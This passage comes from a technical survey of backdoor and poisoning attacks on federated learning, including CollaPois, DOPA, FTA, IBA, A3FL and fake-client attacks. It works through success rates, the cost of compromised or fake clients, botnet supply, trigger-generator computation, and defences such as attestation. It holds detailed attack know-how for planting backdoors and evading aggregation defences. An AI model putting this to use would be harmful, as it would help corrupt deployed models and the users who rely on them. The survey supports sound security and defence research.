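The attacker was not guaranteed a client in any given round. When it controlled 28 of the 5,600 clients, or 0.5%, at least one of them took part in about a quarter of rounds. When it controlled five, that fell to about one round in twenty. The figures for FEMNIST are less clear, because Lai and colleagues describe seven compromised clients as 0.5% of the population, but seven out of 3,400 is 0.2%.

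With 1% of clients compromised and no defence, CollaPois beat data poisoning, model replacement and the distributed backdoor attack on both datasets. On the tweets, its average success rate was 25.56% higher than that of data poisoning, the next best attack. On FEMNIST, its average success rate was 91.25%.

Differences between clients' data helped the attack much less than the theorem suggests. The average success rate was 83.33% when each client's data was concentrated in very few classes and 79.89% when the classes were spread almost evenly. Under MetaFed, a training method that gives each client a personalised model, the attack did slightly better with more even data. So most of the advantage over data poisoning must come from giving all the compromised clients the same model X, and only a little from disagreements among the honest clients.

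An attacker with few clients also has little data for training X. Lai and colleagues trained it on the compromised clients' validation examples, which were 15% of each client's data. For the smallest FEMNIST attack, with four clients of average size, that comes to roughly 140 images. An attacker could add data from elsewhere with some extra preparation.

### The worst-affected clients and the average

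When the attacker controlled 0.5% of clients, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against 15% of honest clients, despite the server's defence. In the tweet dataset, that would be about 840 people affected by 28 compromised clients. The attack had lower success rates against the other 85% of honest clients, so this result is much weaker than an average success rate of 70%.

The attack's success can vary between clients because each one tests the trigger on its own data. Two of the three training methods in the study also adapt the model to each client, so the backdoor may survive in only some versions. Lai and colleagues argue that an average can hide serious harm to a minority, which gives defenders a good reason to check individual clients.

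To find the worst-affected clients, they added each client's ordinary accuracy to its attack success rate and ranked the totals. One FEMNIST test shows how much the choice of group matters:

| Group of honest clients | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 98.49% |
| Next 24% | 67.11% |
| Next 25% | 58.21% |
| Bottom half | 31.60% |

These figures average about 47% across all honest clients. The attack can look almost certain to work or more likely to fail than succeed, depending on which clients are counted.

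The worst-affected clients had label distributions most like those in the attacker's own data. An attacker who wants to reach particular people would therefore need compromised clients with data similar to theirs. For an attacker placing an advertisement in a keyboard, the average is more useful because it better indicates how many users will see the advertisement.

Ranking clients by measured success rate also exaggerates the differences between them. Clients in the tweet experiment have an average of about 27 test examples each. If the trigger worked 60% of the time on every client, the measured rates would still vary by chance, and the top quarter would average about 72%.

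Another problem is that the success rate formula, as printed, includes test examples that already belong to the class the attacker wants. A client whose data is mostly of that class would appear badly affected even with a clean model. Tweets are usually labelled just positive or negative, so a clean model could show an attack success rate of around 50% on the tweet dataset. This makes the absolute figures hard to interpret, but it does not explain why CollaPois beat data poisoning, since the same formula applied to both.

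The attack's success rate on the worst-affected quarter of clients stayed high even when the smallest shares of clients were compromised. Across datasets and defences, it averaged 86.12% with 0.5% of clients compromised and 74.65% with 0.1%. The main exception was FEMNIST with 0.1% compromised, where clipping or added noise cut the success rate to 4.55% but also reduced ordinary accuracy by 23.83%.

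### DOPA

DOPA puts its effort into the trigger. Honest clients train on different data, so a trigger that works on today's global model may stop working once their updates arrive. Qin and colleagues therefore have the attacker imitate those clients in advance:

1. The attacker makes several copies of the global model, three by default.
2. It trains each copy briefly on a different part of its own data, at a different learning rate, so that the copies drift apart as honest clients' models would.
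3. It starts with a random patch of pixels and adjusts them until the patch makes the copies give the wrong label it wants. The adjustments are larger when the copies agree on what to change.
4. It adds the finished patch to some of its training images, relabels them, trains on them and sends the resulting update.

The attacker repeats the last step whenever the server picks the attacker's client. DOPA uses one patch for all images, so it does not need a trigger generator.

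Qin and colleagues compared DOPA with two earlier attacks. A3FL, from 2023, also optimises its trigger, and Neurotoxin, from 2022, directs the backdoor into parameters that honest clients rarely change. Each attack started from a clean, already trained model, in a setup with 100 clients, and lasted 50 rounds. The table gives the average success rate over the next ten rounds, for CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven data. The FLTrust defence compares the direction of each update with that of an update the server computes from trusted data.

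| Defence | Neurotoxin, 1 client | Neurotoxin, 10 clients | A3FL, 1 client | A3FL, 5 clients | DOPA, 1 client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 63.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Tight clipping | 0.4% | 0.5% | 23.7% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| Median | 0.5% | 0.6% | 13.4% | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Krum | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 7.9% | 42.8% |
| FLTrust | 0.4% | 0.4% | 25.3% | 96.2% | 46.0% |

Without a defence, DOPA barely reduces the number of clients needed, because A3FL already reaches 99.2% with one client. DOPA helps more against some defences, such as the median, where one DOPA client did far better than five A3FL clients. Against FLTrust, however, five A3FL clients did much better than one DOPA client. DOPA also helps when the data is extremely uneven. Under plain averaging, A3FL with one client then fell to 17%, while DOPA stayed at almost 100%.

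Some of DOPA's success does not come from malicious updates. Qin and colleagues tried a finished trigger on a model that had never received one, and it worked 50.38% of the time. The trigger is partly an adversarial pattern, meaning a change to the input that fools even an honestly trained model. In some runs with Krum, the server rejected every malicious update, yet the success rate still reached 40% to 50%. The attack may therefore have reached the 42.8% in the table without planting a backdoor, and the same could be true of the 46.0% for FLTrust.

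An attacker satisfied with those rates might need no compromised clients, only a similar model to prepare the patch on. But the effect depends on the task. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset, DOPA's success rate against Krum was below 1%. Without a defence, DOPA's rate was 78% and A3FL's was 58%.

DOPA needs little computation. On one desktop graphics card, it took 61 seconds to optimise the trigger for one round on CIFAR-10 and 153 seconds on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 179 and 782 seconds for A3FL. Qin and colleagues also give times of 141 and 420 seconds for Neurotoxin, but they do not describe it as optimising a trigger, so those times presumably cover other work. If the attacker repeats the optimisation at each of five expected turns, DOPA needs about 5 minutes of computing on CIFAR-10 and 13 minutes on Tiny ImageNet, though a phone would take much longer.

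### How much the methods save

The clearest measurement of what a shared model X saves comes from an earlier version of CollaPois. Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?*, attacked a system in which the server generates a separate model for each client. They compared their attack with data poisoning on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and no defence, and reported the average success rate across all of them:

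| Compromised clients | Shared model X | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.92% | 10.58% |
| 5 | 64.00% | 17.87% |
| 10 | 70.38% | 29.90% |
| 15 | 73.45% | 41.53% |
| 20 | 75.70% | 50.57% |

One client with the shared model did slightly better than 15 clients with data poisoning, and five did better than 20. Both attacks faced the same server and were judged by the same measure of success, so the reduction in clients comes from the method. This is the only comparison here that counts the clients needed for roughly the same success rate. Part of the reduction may come from better data, since the attacker can collect a balanced set of examples for training X, which ordinary compromised clients lack.

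Even with this method, compromising one client was not enough for a high average success rate. In the same study, with noise added as a defence and a single client compromised, the backdoor's success rate exceeded 40% on 10 of the 100 clients. An attacker can claim to need very few clients if affecting a minority of users is enough, as with the 15% of clients in the later study. That part of the saving depends on how success is measured, and it would disappear if the attacker needed the backdoor to work for most users.

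Participation matters more for DOPA. Its one client is selected five times on average, but under random selection it has about an 11% chance of being selected two or fewer times. Qin and colleagues ran all their experiments with the same random seed, so the results do not show how much the attack weakens when the client is selected less often than expected. *SPA* (2025) also studies a single client that takes part in a limited number of rounds.

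Infrequent participation also explains much of Neurotoxin's poor result. The attacker took part in 40 consecutive rounds in Neurotoxin's original test, but was picked fewer than ten times in the comparison with DOPA. When Qin and colleagues gave Neurotoxin ten clients and 100 rounds, its success rate rose considerably. The gap between 0.8% and 100% in the table therefore exaggerates DOPA's advantage over an attacker who can wait.

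Both attacks still need many devices in a large system. In the million-phone system, DOPA would need 1,000 phones to be picked as often, and CollaPois at a 0.5% share would need 5,000. Even the smallest share tested for CollaPois, 0.1%, is ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues think a realistic attacker could reach by model poisoning.

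## The price of a compromised or fake client

The 0.01% limit is based on a judgement that breaking into a larger share of phones would be too expensive for an attacker. The only price that Shejwalkar and colleagues give is about $25 for a physical device. Two years later, Mozaffari and colleagues priced a compromised client at $100 and a fake one at $1. Neither paper cites market data for its figures. The $25 is the price of a device, whereas the $100 and the $1 are prices for control over other people's devices.

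### The items on the 2022 list

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider what it would take to build a large network of compromised clients for model poisoning. The attacker can buy devices, pay for access to devices someone else has hijacked, or hijack devices itself. An attacker who buys a device still has to break into its operating system to control the training software.

To keep a compromised or fake client running, the attacker has to evade antimalware programs and anti-abuse services, which check whether a device and its software are genuine. The engineers who maintain the malicious code also have to keep up with the operator's frequent changes to what the model is being trained to do.

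Shejwalkar and colleagues give no price for breaking in, hiding or engineering. Engineering is largely a fixed cost, so it adds most to the price per client in small attacks. If the engineers cost $100,000, they add $1,000 per client to an attack with 100 clients, which is forty times the price of the device, but only $1 per client to an attack with 100,000.

A bought phone has genuine hardware, but it is closer to a fake client than to a compromised one because it has no user and therefore no user data. This is a drawback in an attack such as CollaPois, which trains its model X on data from the clients it has taken over.

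*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) identifies coordination as another burden on the attacker. In many attacks, the malicious clients share information and send matching updates, so the attacker has to run a control server that can reach all of them. Firewalls may detect the traffic, devices drop out of contact, and the whole attack can fail if the server does. The paper presents an untargeted attack that avoids this burden because the clients never communicate. Among backdoor attacks, CollaPois has to deliver X to every compromised client, while DOPA's original test used only one, so there was nothing to coordinate.

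### Where the practical shares come from

Shejwalkar and colleagues set limits of 0.1% of the whole population for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. They based these limits on surveys of federated learning and discussions among experts, and did not calculate them from the $25 figure. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, the limits would be a million phones for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning. The 25% that some earlier attack papers assumed would be 250 million phones.

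A fixed percentage works less well as a limit on an attacker's share of clients in small systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply their limit to populations of about a thousand clients or more. But 0.01% of a thousand is a tenth of a client, and anyone can buy one phone and install an app on it. The number of devices an attacker can afford depends on its budget, so the share of clients it can control should fall as the population grows.

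Other researchers use much higher figures. Chen and colleagues consider it practical for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of clients, which is 10 to 1,000 times the limits from 2022. They call larger shares economically implausible but give no prices, and in their simulations 1% is a single client. Mouri and colleagues report that untargeted attacks typically need about 20% of clients, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million, and consider a coordinated network of that size impractical.

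Shejwalkar and colleagues think that an attacker who controls 10% or more of the clients is more likely to be an insider at the company that makes the app. Such a person could probably control the server too, and would not need to buy clients.

Their limits also assume that the service already keeps fake clients out, so the low shares apply only to well-protected services. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix that before using federated learning.

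### A dollar per hijacked device

Mozaffari and colleagues imagine an attack on an application that runs on traffic cameras or wi-fi routers. They assume that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device for $1, and that 1% of hijacked devices run the target application. The seller usually does not know which ones, so the attacker has to buy 100 devices, for $100, to get one compromised real client. A fake client costs only $1, because the attacker can install the application on any hijacked device.

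For an attack with m malicious clients in total, of which m′ are real clients in the mixed version, the costs in dollars are:

- Compromised clients only: 100m
- Fake clients only: m
- Hybrid of the two: 100m′ or m, whichever is larger

The hybrid formula takes the larger number because the attacker reuses the devices that lack the application. To get five real clients, the attacker buys 500 devices, about 495 of which lack the application. It can run 244 fake clients on those at no extra cost, so the total is $500. Paying for the real and fake clients separately would cost $744.

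The formula for compromised clients assumes that an attacker who wants 200 real clients buys 20,000 devices and discards the other 19,800, even though those could have served as fake clients. That would make sense only if the service refused fake clients, and then the hybrid attack would not work either. The two prices are therefore better read as prices for attacking different targets than as options for the same attacker.

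A fake client may cost less than $1. An attacker needs only free software to emulate phones on a computer, so fake clients would cost almost nothing if the service admits them.

Fake clients have a small disadvantage in numbers. Compromising a client removes an honest one, but adding a fake client leaves all the honest ones in place. To make up a share s of the whole population in a system with K honest clients, the attacker needs:

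Fake clients = s × K/(1 − s)

With 1,000 honest clients, a 20% share takes 250 fake clients, compared with 200 compromised ones. A 50% share takes 1,000 instead of 500.

### The hybrid attack

The hybrid attack gives fake clients the data they lack in four steps:

1. The attacker compromises a few real clients and collects all their data.
2. It trains a diffusion model on that data. This is an image generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures in many small steps.
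3. It generates new images and spreads them unevenly over the fake clients, to imitate the differences between real users.
4. In each round, it uses some of this synthetic data to work out what honest updates probably look like, and then constructs a malicious update that the aggregation rule is likely to accept.

Mozaffari and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 images divided among 1,000 clients. In each of 2,000 rounds, the server picked 25 clients at random and combined their updates by taking the median. The table shows the results when 20% of all clients were malicious.

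| Attack | Compromised clients | Fake clients | Cost | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 76.05% |
| Compromised only | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.61% |
| Hybrid | 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.49% |
| Hybrid | 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.29% |
| Fake only | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.78% |

The hybrid attack cut the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11.49%, almost as low as the 10.61% from 200 compromised clients, at a fortieth of the price. Guessing among the dataset's ten classes would get 10%. The difference between the two attacks is too small to mean much, because the hybrid results varied by about six points between runs. Even one real client made a large difference, and that version cost no more than using fake clients alone.

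The hybrid did less well on handwritten characters. With 3,400 clients and a 20% malicious share, compromised clients reduced accuracy from 84.29% to 69.93% for $68,000. A hybrid with 17 compromised clients reduced it to 73.12% for $1,700, and fake clients alone reduced it to 78.48% for $850.

These attacks were all untargeted poisoning, so $500 is not the price of a backdoor. Mozaffari and colleagues did not test whether fake clients with synthetic data could plant one.

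The $500 also leaves out the diffusion model, and neither the published paper nor Mozaffari and colleagues' longer version gives the hardware or time that training took. They ran the generator separately for each class of image and produced five images per class for every fake client, or 12,200 images for 244 fake clients. Each image took 2,000 steps, for a total of about 24 million. The five compromised clients would have held only about 250 real images between them.

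This is one-time preparation, like training a trigger generator. The attacker could avoid compromising anyone if it had public data similar to the clients' own, but Mozaffari and colleagues note that such data is often unavailable.

### How much depends on the 1%

The hundredfold difference between the two prices comes from the assumption that 1% of hijacked devices run the application. If a device costs d and a share p of devices run the application, a fake client costs d and a compromised client costs d/p. A compromised client therefore costs 1/p times as much as a fake one, whatever the price of a device.

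Mozaffari and colleagues chose 1% "for concreteness" and did not test other values. The table recalculates the cost of the CIFAR-10 attack for several other percentages, still at $1 per device.

| Devices that run the application | One compromised client | 200 compromised clients | Hybrid with 5 compromised | 251 fake clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $200,000 | $5,000 | $251 |
| 1% | $100 | $20,000 | $500 | $251 |
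| 10% | $10 | $2,000 | $249 | $251 |
| 50% | $2 | $400 | $249 | $251 |
| 100% | $1 | $200 | $249 | $251 |

If half the devices ran the application, the hybrid would save only $151, and running the diffusion model could cost that much. With 1% of devices running it, the hybrid would save $19,500. Above about 80%, compromised clients would be the cheapest of the three options, since the attacker would need fewer of them.

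The right value depends on the target. A popular keyboard may be on a large share of phones, while a traffic-prediction program is probably on very few cameras. The hybrid attack therefore saves the most against rare applications, although having few users may also make them less attractive targets.

At $1 per hijacked device, a compromised client costs more than a $25 phone only if fewer than 4% of hijacked devices run the application. Even then, the bought phone doesn't come with a user's data.

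### The supply of hijacked devices

Criminals sell access to large numbers of hijacked devices. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the operators of four networks had hijacked more than three million devices worldwide by March 2026, mostly video recorders, web cameras, wi-fi routers and similar equipment. The operators sold access to other criminals, who used the devices to flood computers and servers with traffic.

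Mozaffari and colleagues had these kinds of device in mind, so their scenario is realistic in that respect. But the announcement does not give a price or list the applications the devices ran, so it supports neither the $1 nor the 1%. It is also weak evidence about phones, which have different protections and are the clients in most of the best-known federated learning systems.

The supply of three million devices also limits the attacker. If 1% of them ran the target application, all four networks together would contain about 30,000 real clients, or 3% of the population in an application with a million clients. That share is far more than the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning, but much less than the 20% in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

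The same limit applies inside that experiment. Suppose the application has 1,000 clients and runs on 1% of all devices of its kind. There are then 100,000 such devices, and an attacker who buys at random has to control 20,000 of them, a fifth of the total, to compromise 200 clients, a fifth of the application's clients. The cost model assumes the price stays at $1 however many devices the attacker wants.

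Authorities can also shut these networks down. In March 2026, the United States seized servers and internet domains that the operators used, while Canada and Germany acted against the operators themselves. An attacker who rented clients from such a network could lose all of them during a training run. Planting a backdoor can require control of the same devices for days or longer, whereas flooding a server may take only minutes. A one-off price of $1 does not include the cost of replacing lost devices.

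### What fake clients can do

As early as 2018, *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* pointed out that if every client has equal influence, an attacker with enough fake identities, known as Sybils, can outweigh any number of honest clients. The effect of such an attack depends largely on what updates a client with no real data can send.

MPAF, an attack from 2022, requires very little from fake clients. The attacker takes a model with random parameters, which is no better than guessing. Each fake client sends the difference between that model and the current global model, multiplied by a large number. As in CollaPois, these updates pull the global model toward one the attacker chose, but here the chosen model is useless. MPAF can ruin the global model but can't plant a backdoor, since the random model contains none.

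The effect of MPAF depends heavily on the aggregation rule. The next table shows the fall in CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percentage points, when 10% of the population is malicious. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Multi-Krum repeats Krum's selection to choose several updates, then averages them. The two middle columns use five compromised clients and 106 fake ones.

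| Aggregation rule | Fake clients without data (MPAF), $112 | Fake clients with copied images, $500 | Fake clients with diffusion images, $500 | Compromised clients, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27 | 11 | 43 | 43 |
| Trimmed mean | 40 | 10 | 56 | 56 |
| Norm clipping | 26 | 5 | 34 | 37 |
| Multi-Krum | 1 | 7 | 48 | 49 |

Multi-Krum almost completely stopped fake clients that had no data, but those with diffusion images did nearly as much damage as compromised clients that cost 20 times more. Copying the stolen images worked much less well, and against three of the four rules it was worse than having no data. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that copied images produce updates too similar to one another to help the attacker find an effective one. The hybrid attack therefore depends on the generator, which makes the generator's missing price more important.

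The attacker may not need a diffusion model, however. An older type of image generator reduced accuracy by 41 points against the median and 44 against Multi-Krum, close to the diffusion model's results.

A later attack, PoisonedFL, does much more damage without any real data. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that MPAF's updates often cancel each other out, because more than 35% of their values changed sign from one round to the next. In PoisonedFL, the fake clients choose a random direction at the start and push the global model that way in every round.

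The test used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. The paper calls this 20% fake clients, measured against the genuine ones, but they make up 16.7% of all clients. The attack was run on five datasets against plain averaging and eight defences, including Multi-Krum. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the global model ended up close to random guessing or worse, and its error rate rose by at least 15.8 percentage points in all 45. Multi-Krum's success against MPAF therefore did not carry over to this attack, and fake clients can do serious damage without real data.

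PoisonedFL is still untargeted, and without data it is easier to ruin a model than to add a hidden behaviour while keeping the model useful. But *DarkFed* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations that fake clients with no data for the task can plant backdoors too. The fake clients made up 5% to 25% of the 100 clients simulated. Even 5% would take about 53,000 fake clients in a system with a million genuine phones.

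### Attestation and enrolment checks

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could get thousands of fake clients into a real service. Xie and colleagues think it is practical, for example by emulating phones on a laptop to join the system behind Google's keyboard. Mozaffari and colleagues think that services like Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri would block large numbers of fake clients, and that applications built on third-party software are more vulnerable. Mouri and colleagues also expect verification to catch many fake clients, and think malware on real devices is a more realistic way to control a large share of clients.

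None of the studies tested a live service. Two of the four researchers on the 2022 study, which assumes good protection, worked at Google, so they had reason to know how its systems work but also had a stake in the conclusion.

One way to keep fake clients out is attestation, in which a device proves that its hardware and software are genuine. In 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues gave Android's SafetyNet as an example. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes a stricter system, called Sentinel, that checks every update:

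1. At the start of a round, the server sends each client a new random number.
2. While the client trains, the system records how the training program runs and what happens to its important variables.
3. A protected part of the client's processor signs this record, together with the update and the random number.
4. The server accepts the update only if the signature is valid and the record fits a normal training run. The random number prevents a client from reusing an old report.

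An emulated phone has no genuine processor to sign with, so the attacker would need a real device for every fake client. At $25 per device, the 53,000 fake clients would cost about $1.3 million instead of $53,000. By Mozaffari and colleagues' figures, a compromised client would then cost four times as much as a fake one, instead of a hundred times as much.

Sentinel should also make compromised clients less useful. The server would reject an update that the attacker wrote directly, which would rule out model replacement and the updates CollaPois sends. Data poisoning would be harder to catch, because a client that runs the normal program on mislabelled pictures produces a normal record.

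Checks of this kind do not appear to be standard. Chen and colleagues examined 14 platforms and list only Huawei's as supporting the protected processor areas that these checks need. They count that support as a privacy feature.

An operator can also check identities when clients enrol, which is easier with a few known institutions than with millions of phones. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested such a check on a model trained on medical records. The check rejected every fake client in every round, and the model scored 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

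Without the gate, ten fake clients that trained on real records with inverted labels pushed the score below 0.26, whether the system used the median, the trimmed mean, Krum or norm clipping. The attack was again untargeted, but it shows that an attacker can take over a small system with open enrolment using few fake clients, since ten were enough to form a majority here.

An identity check does not examine an enrolled client's training data. When the two largest clients in the study inverted their own labels, the score fell as low as 0.204.

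## Training trigger generators and other extra computation

An attacker who has acquired clients still has to compute the malicious updates they send. Some attacks need very little computation, but others train a second neural network in every attacked round or simulate the whole federated system in advance.

Most of the extra computation goes into designing the trigger. A fixed patch of pixels takes no computation to design, but the global model has to learn it from the few malicious updates included in training. An attacker can instead use computing time to find a trigger that the model learns more easily, which may reduce the number of malicious clients or rounds the attack needs. DOPA optimizes one patch for all images, while a trigger generator produces a different change for each image.

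Qiao and colleagues explain why using a generator helps their attack, FTA. An image classifier turns a picture into internal features and then maps those features to a label. A picture with a patch has features unlike those of any ordinary class, so the malicious client has to train the model to link them to the attacker's label, which takes large changes to its parameters. A generator can alter each picture until its features resemble those of the class the attacker wants. The model already maps such features to the attacker's label, so the malicious update can be smaller.

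In a comparison of the features of 100 triggered pictures with those of 1,000 ordinary ones, pictures with a square patch formed a separate group, while FTA's overlapped with the attacker's chosen class. FTA also worked faster. After 50 rounds on CIFAR-10, its success rate was on average about 60 percentage points higher than the other attacks'.

### How FTA works

Each time the server picks the malicious client, the client goes through these steps:

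1. It downloads the global model and keeps the model's parameters fixed.
2. It trains the generator, a small network that takes in an image and puts out a change to each pixel. Training adjusts the generator until its changes make the fixed model give the attacker's label. If a change exceeds a size limit, the client scales it down to the limit.
3. It then keeps the generator fixed, adds the changes to 20% of its training images and relabels them. It trains the classifier on these and the ordinary images together.
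4. It sends the resulting update to the server.

By the client's next turn, the global model has changed, so the client continues to train the same generator on the new version.

In mathematical terms, this is an optimisation problem with two levels. The outer level looks for classifier parameters θ that work well on both ordinary and triggered images:

minimise over θ: Σ L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ L(f(x + g(x; ξ\*); θ), c)

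The inner level looks for the generator parameters ξ\* that best fool that classifier:

ξ\* = the ξ that minimises Σ L(f(x + g(x; ξ); θ), c), with ‖g(x; ξ)‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, g is the generator, y is an image's correct label and c is the label the attacker wants. L is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The first sum in the outer level covers ordinary images, and the other sums cover images that receive a trigger. The limit ε was 1.5 for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows a typical change of about 3% of the range.

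An exact solution would require training a new generator after every small change to the classifier. Qiao and colleagues tried alternating between training the two, but this made training unstable and the backdoor weaker. So on each turn they train the generator once, then the classifier once. The classifier changes little in these few passes over the data, so the generator still fits it at the end.

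An attacker who controls several clients also has them pool part of their data before training trigger generators, because generators trained on different clients' data produce different triggers, which reinforce each other less.

### What FTA costs per round

Qiao and colleagues timed one round of training on a server with an NVIDIA A40, a professional graphics card. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

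| Dataset | Honest training | Fixed patch | FTA | Neurotoxin | FTA / honest | Neurotoxin / honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.62 s | 1.67 s | 2.04 s | 3.39 s | 1.26 | 2.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.11 s | 14.81 s | 18.38 s | 27.85 s | 1.30 | 1.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.92 s | 38.52 s | 46.98 s | 76.38 s | 1.24 | 2.01 |

Neurotoxin takes about twice as long as honest training because its client also does a complete honest training run each round. FTA adds only a generator with a few layers.

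Qiao and colleagues report that FTA adds less than 30% in time and 25% in computational cost, by which they seem to mean memory. Both figures are too low for CIFAR-10, where FTA took 30.3% more time and 35% more memory (169 megabytes instead of 125). The memory figure is also too low for Tiny ImageNet, where FTA took 28% more.

The percentages also depend on how much data the client has. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 50,000 images were divided among 1,000 clients, so an average honest client has 50 images and processes 250 per round over five passes. The generator makes at least 20 passes over 1,024 images, or more than 20,000 in total. That would add more than 30% to an average client's time, so the timed client presumably had far more data than average. The added seconds are therefore a better guide than the percentages. Compared with the fixed-patch attack, the generator added 3.6 seconds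 on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 seconds on Tiny ImageNet.

The timings may also leave out some of the malicious client's ordinary training. In the listed settings for CIFAR-10, a malicious client makes ten passes over its data and an honest client makes five, yet the fixed-patch attack took only 5% longer than honest training, so the timings probably compare equal numbers of passes. If a malicious client made twice as many passes and also trained the generator, it would take about 33 seconds, 2.4 times as long as an honest one.

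The 1,024 images are about 20 times what an average client in this experiment holds, so the attacker would have to get most of them elsewhere. But Qiao and colleagues found that the attack still did well with only 32 images. One client could supply that many, and the generator would have much less to process.

### IBA and Venomancer

The attack in *IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) has two phases. The malicious client first trains the generator in a warm-up phase. Once the triggers fool the client's local model more than 85% of the time, the client also starts to plant the backdoor. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* describes this second phase as data poisoning.

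Dao and colleagues call the 85% rule unrealistic. As they describe it, a client has to keep training its generator until it reaches the threshold, which could delay the round. Under the milder rule in IBA's own documentation, the client trains the generator for a fixed number of passes each turn (3 for MNIST, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 7 for Tiny ImageNet), and the threshold only determines when the client starts planting the backdoor. A generator that is slow to reach the threshold would then use up some of the attacker's turns but would not delay any round. The client can also train the generator when the server has not picked it for a round, so it need not use up turns on this training.

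When an IBA attacker controls several clients, each client trains its own generator, and the attacker averages the generators' parameters much as the server averages models. In a simulation with 200 clients, IBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 exceeded 85% when the attacker controlled five clients (2.5%).

FTA and IBA both train a generator for one chosen label. *Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the generator the label as an extra input, so the attacker can choose the label each time it uses the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one generator can then replace ten, one for each label. Venomancer also replaces the fixed limit on pixel changes with a penalty that grows with the difference between the original and altered pictures. At the end of each round, the attacker copies the most successful generator to all its clients.

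The amount of generator training at each turn can be estimated from the number of passes and the average client's data. These are the figures for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Passes per turn | Images per pass | Images processed per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 20 to 30 | 1,024 | 20,480 to 30,720 |
| IBA | 10 | About 250 | About 2,500 |
| Venomancer | 5 | About 500 | About 2,500 |

Venomancer needs less computation per turn than FTA, but its experiment had many more turns: 1,800, from two malicious clients in each of 900 rounds. If its generator ran as fast as FTA's, those turns would take 9 to 13 minutes on a graphics card, although the networks differ and the estimate is rough.

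Getting those turns is the harder requirement. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 2% of 100 clients. With 10 clients picked at random per round, those two would get about 180 turns in 900 rounds. An attacker would need 20% of the clients to average two turns per round.

### A3FL

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, did without a generator and optimised a single patch. Like DOPA, A3FL looks for a patch that will still work after the honest updates arrive. It prepares for a worst case in which the server knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it:

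1. The client makes a copy of the global model.
2. It adjusts the patch several times so that it fools both the global model and the copy.
3. It trains the copy for one step to give the correct labels despite the patch.
4. It repeats the previous two steps with new images, then uses the finished patch to poison its own training.

If the client adjusts the patch J times in each repetition and makes K repetitions, the number of gradient calculations is:

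K × (2J + 1)

The 2 is there because each adjustment involves two models, and the 1 is the training step for the copy. If K and J were both 10, the client would do 210 gradient calculations before it started to train its malicious update.

Qin and colleagues measured 179 and 782 seconds per round for A3FL. These figures are 50 and 92 times what FTA's generator added on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but the two studies used different hardware and settings. Both also timed Neurotoxin, which allows a rough comparison. A3FL took 1.3 to 1.9 times as long as Neurotoxin and FTA took 0.6 to 0.7 times as long, so by this measure A3FL takes about two to three times as long as FTA.

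Dao and colleagues tested what the extra computing achieves. They gave the attacker 10% of all clients, let the server pick at random, and averaged the success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack:

| Dataset | Fixed patch | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% |
| FEMNIST | 65.2% | 60.1% | 97.6% |

On CIFAR-10, both methods made the same clients far more effective. On FEMNIST, A3FL did slightly worse than a patch that needs no optimisation. Dao and colleagues think small greyscale images leave the attacker less room to find an effective patch, but IBA did well on the same images.

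Researchers found an error in A3FL's published code that allowed pixel values outside the valid range. The attack became much weaker when they corrected it, so results from the original code may be too high.

The extra computation can also be wasted if the server has an effective defence. *Defending the Edge* (2025) proposes a defence that examines the model's internal features. It reduced A3FL's success rate from 92.47% to 1.26%, while two older defences left the rate at about 92%.

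### Training triggers for every class at once

Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, moved the trigger training into a single preparatory phase. The compromised clients behave honestly until the global model is nearly finished (round 200 of 500 on CIFAR-10). They then train ten image-sized triggers, one for each class. The attacker repeatedly averages the clients' triggers and sends the averages back for more training. The clients then add the final triggers to their own images and take part in the remaining rounds as usual.

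Hao and colleagues measure the work in training steps, each of which computes a gradient from one small batch of images. The triggers need:

Steps = P × R′ × E′ × N / (K × B′)

P is the number of compromised clients and K is the total number of clients. N is the total number of training images, so each client holds N/K. B′ is the batch size, E′ is the number of passes between two exchanges of triggers, and R′ is the number of exchanges.

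In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 30 of 100 clients were compromised and exchanged triggers 40 times, with ten passes in between. If they used batches of 50, as in the ordinary training, the count is:

30 × 40 × 10 × 50,000 / (100 × 50) = 120,000 steps

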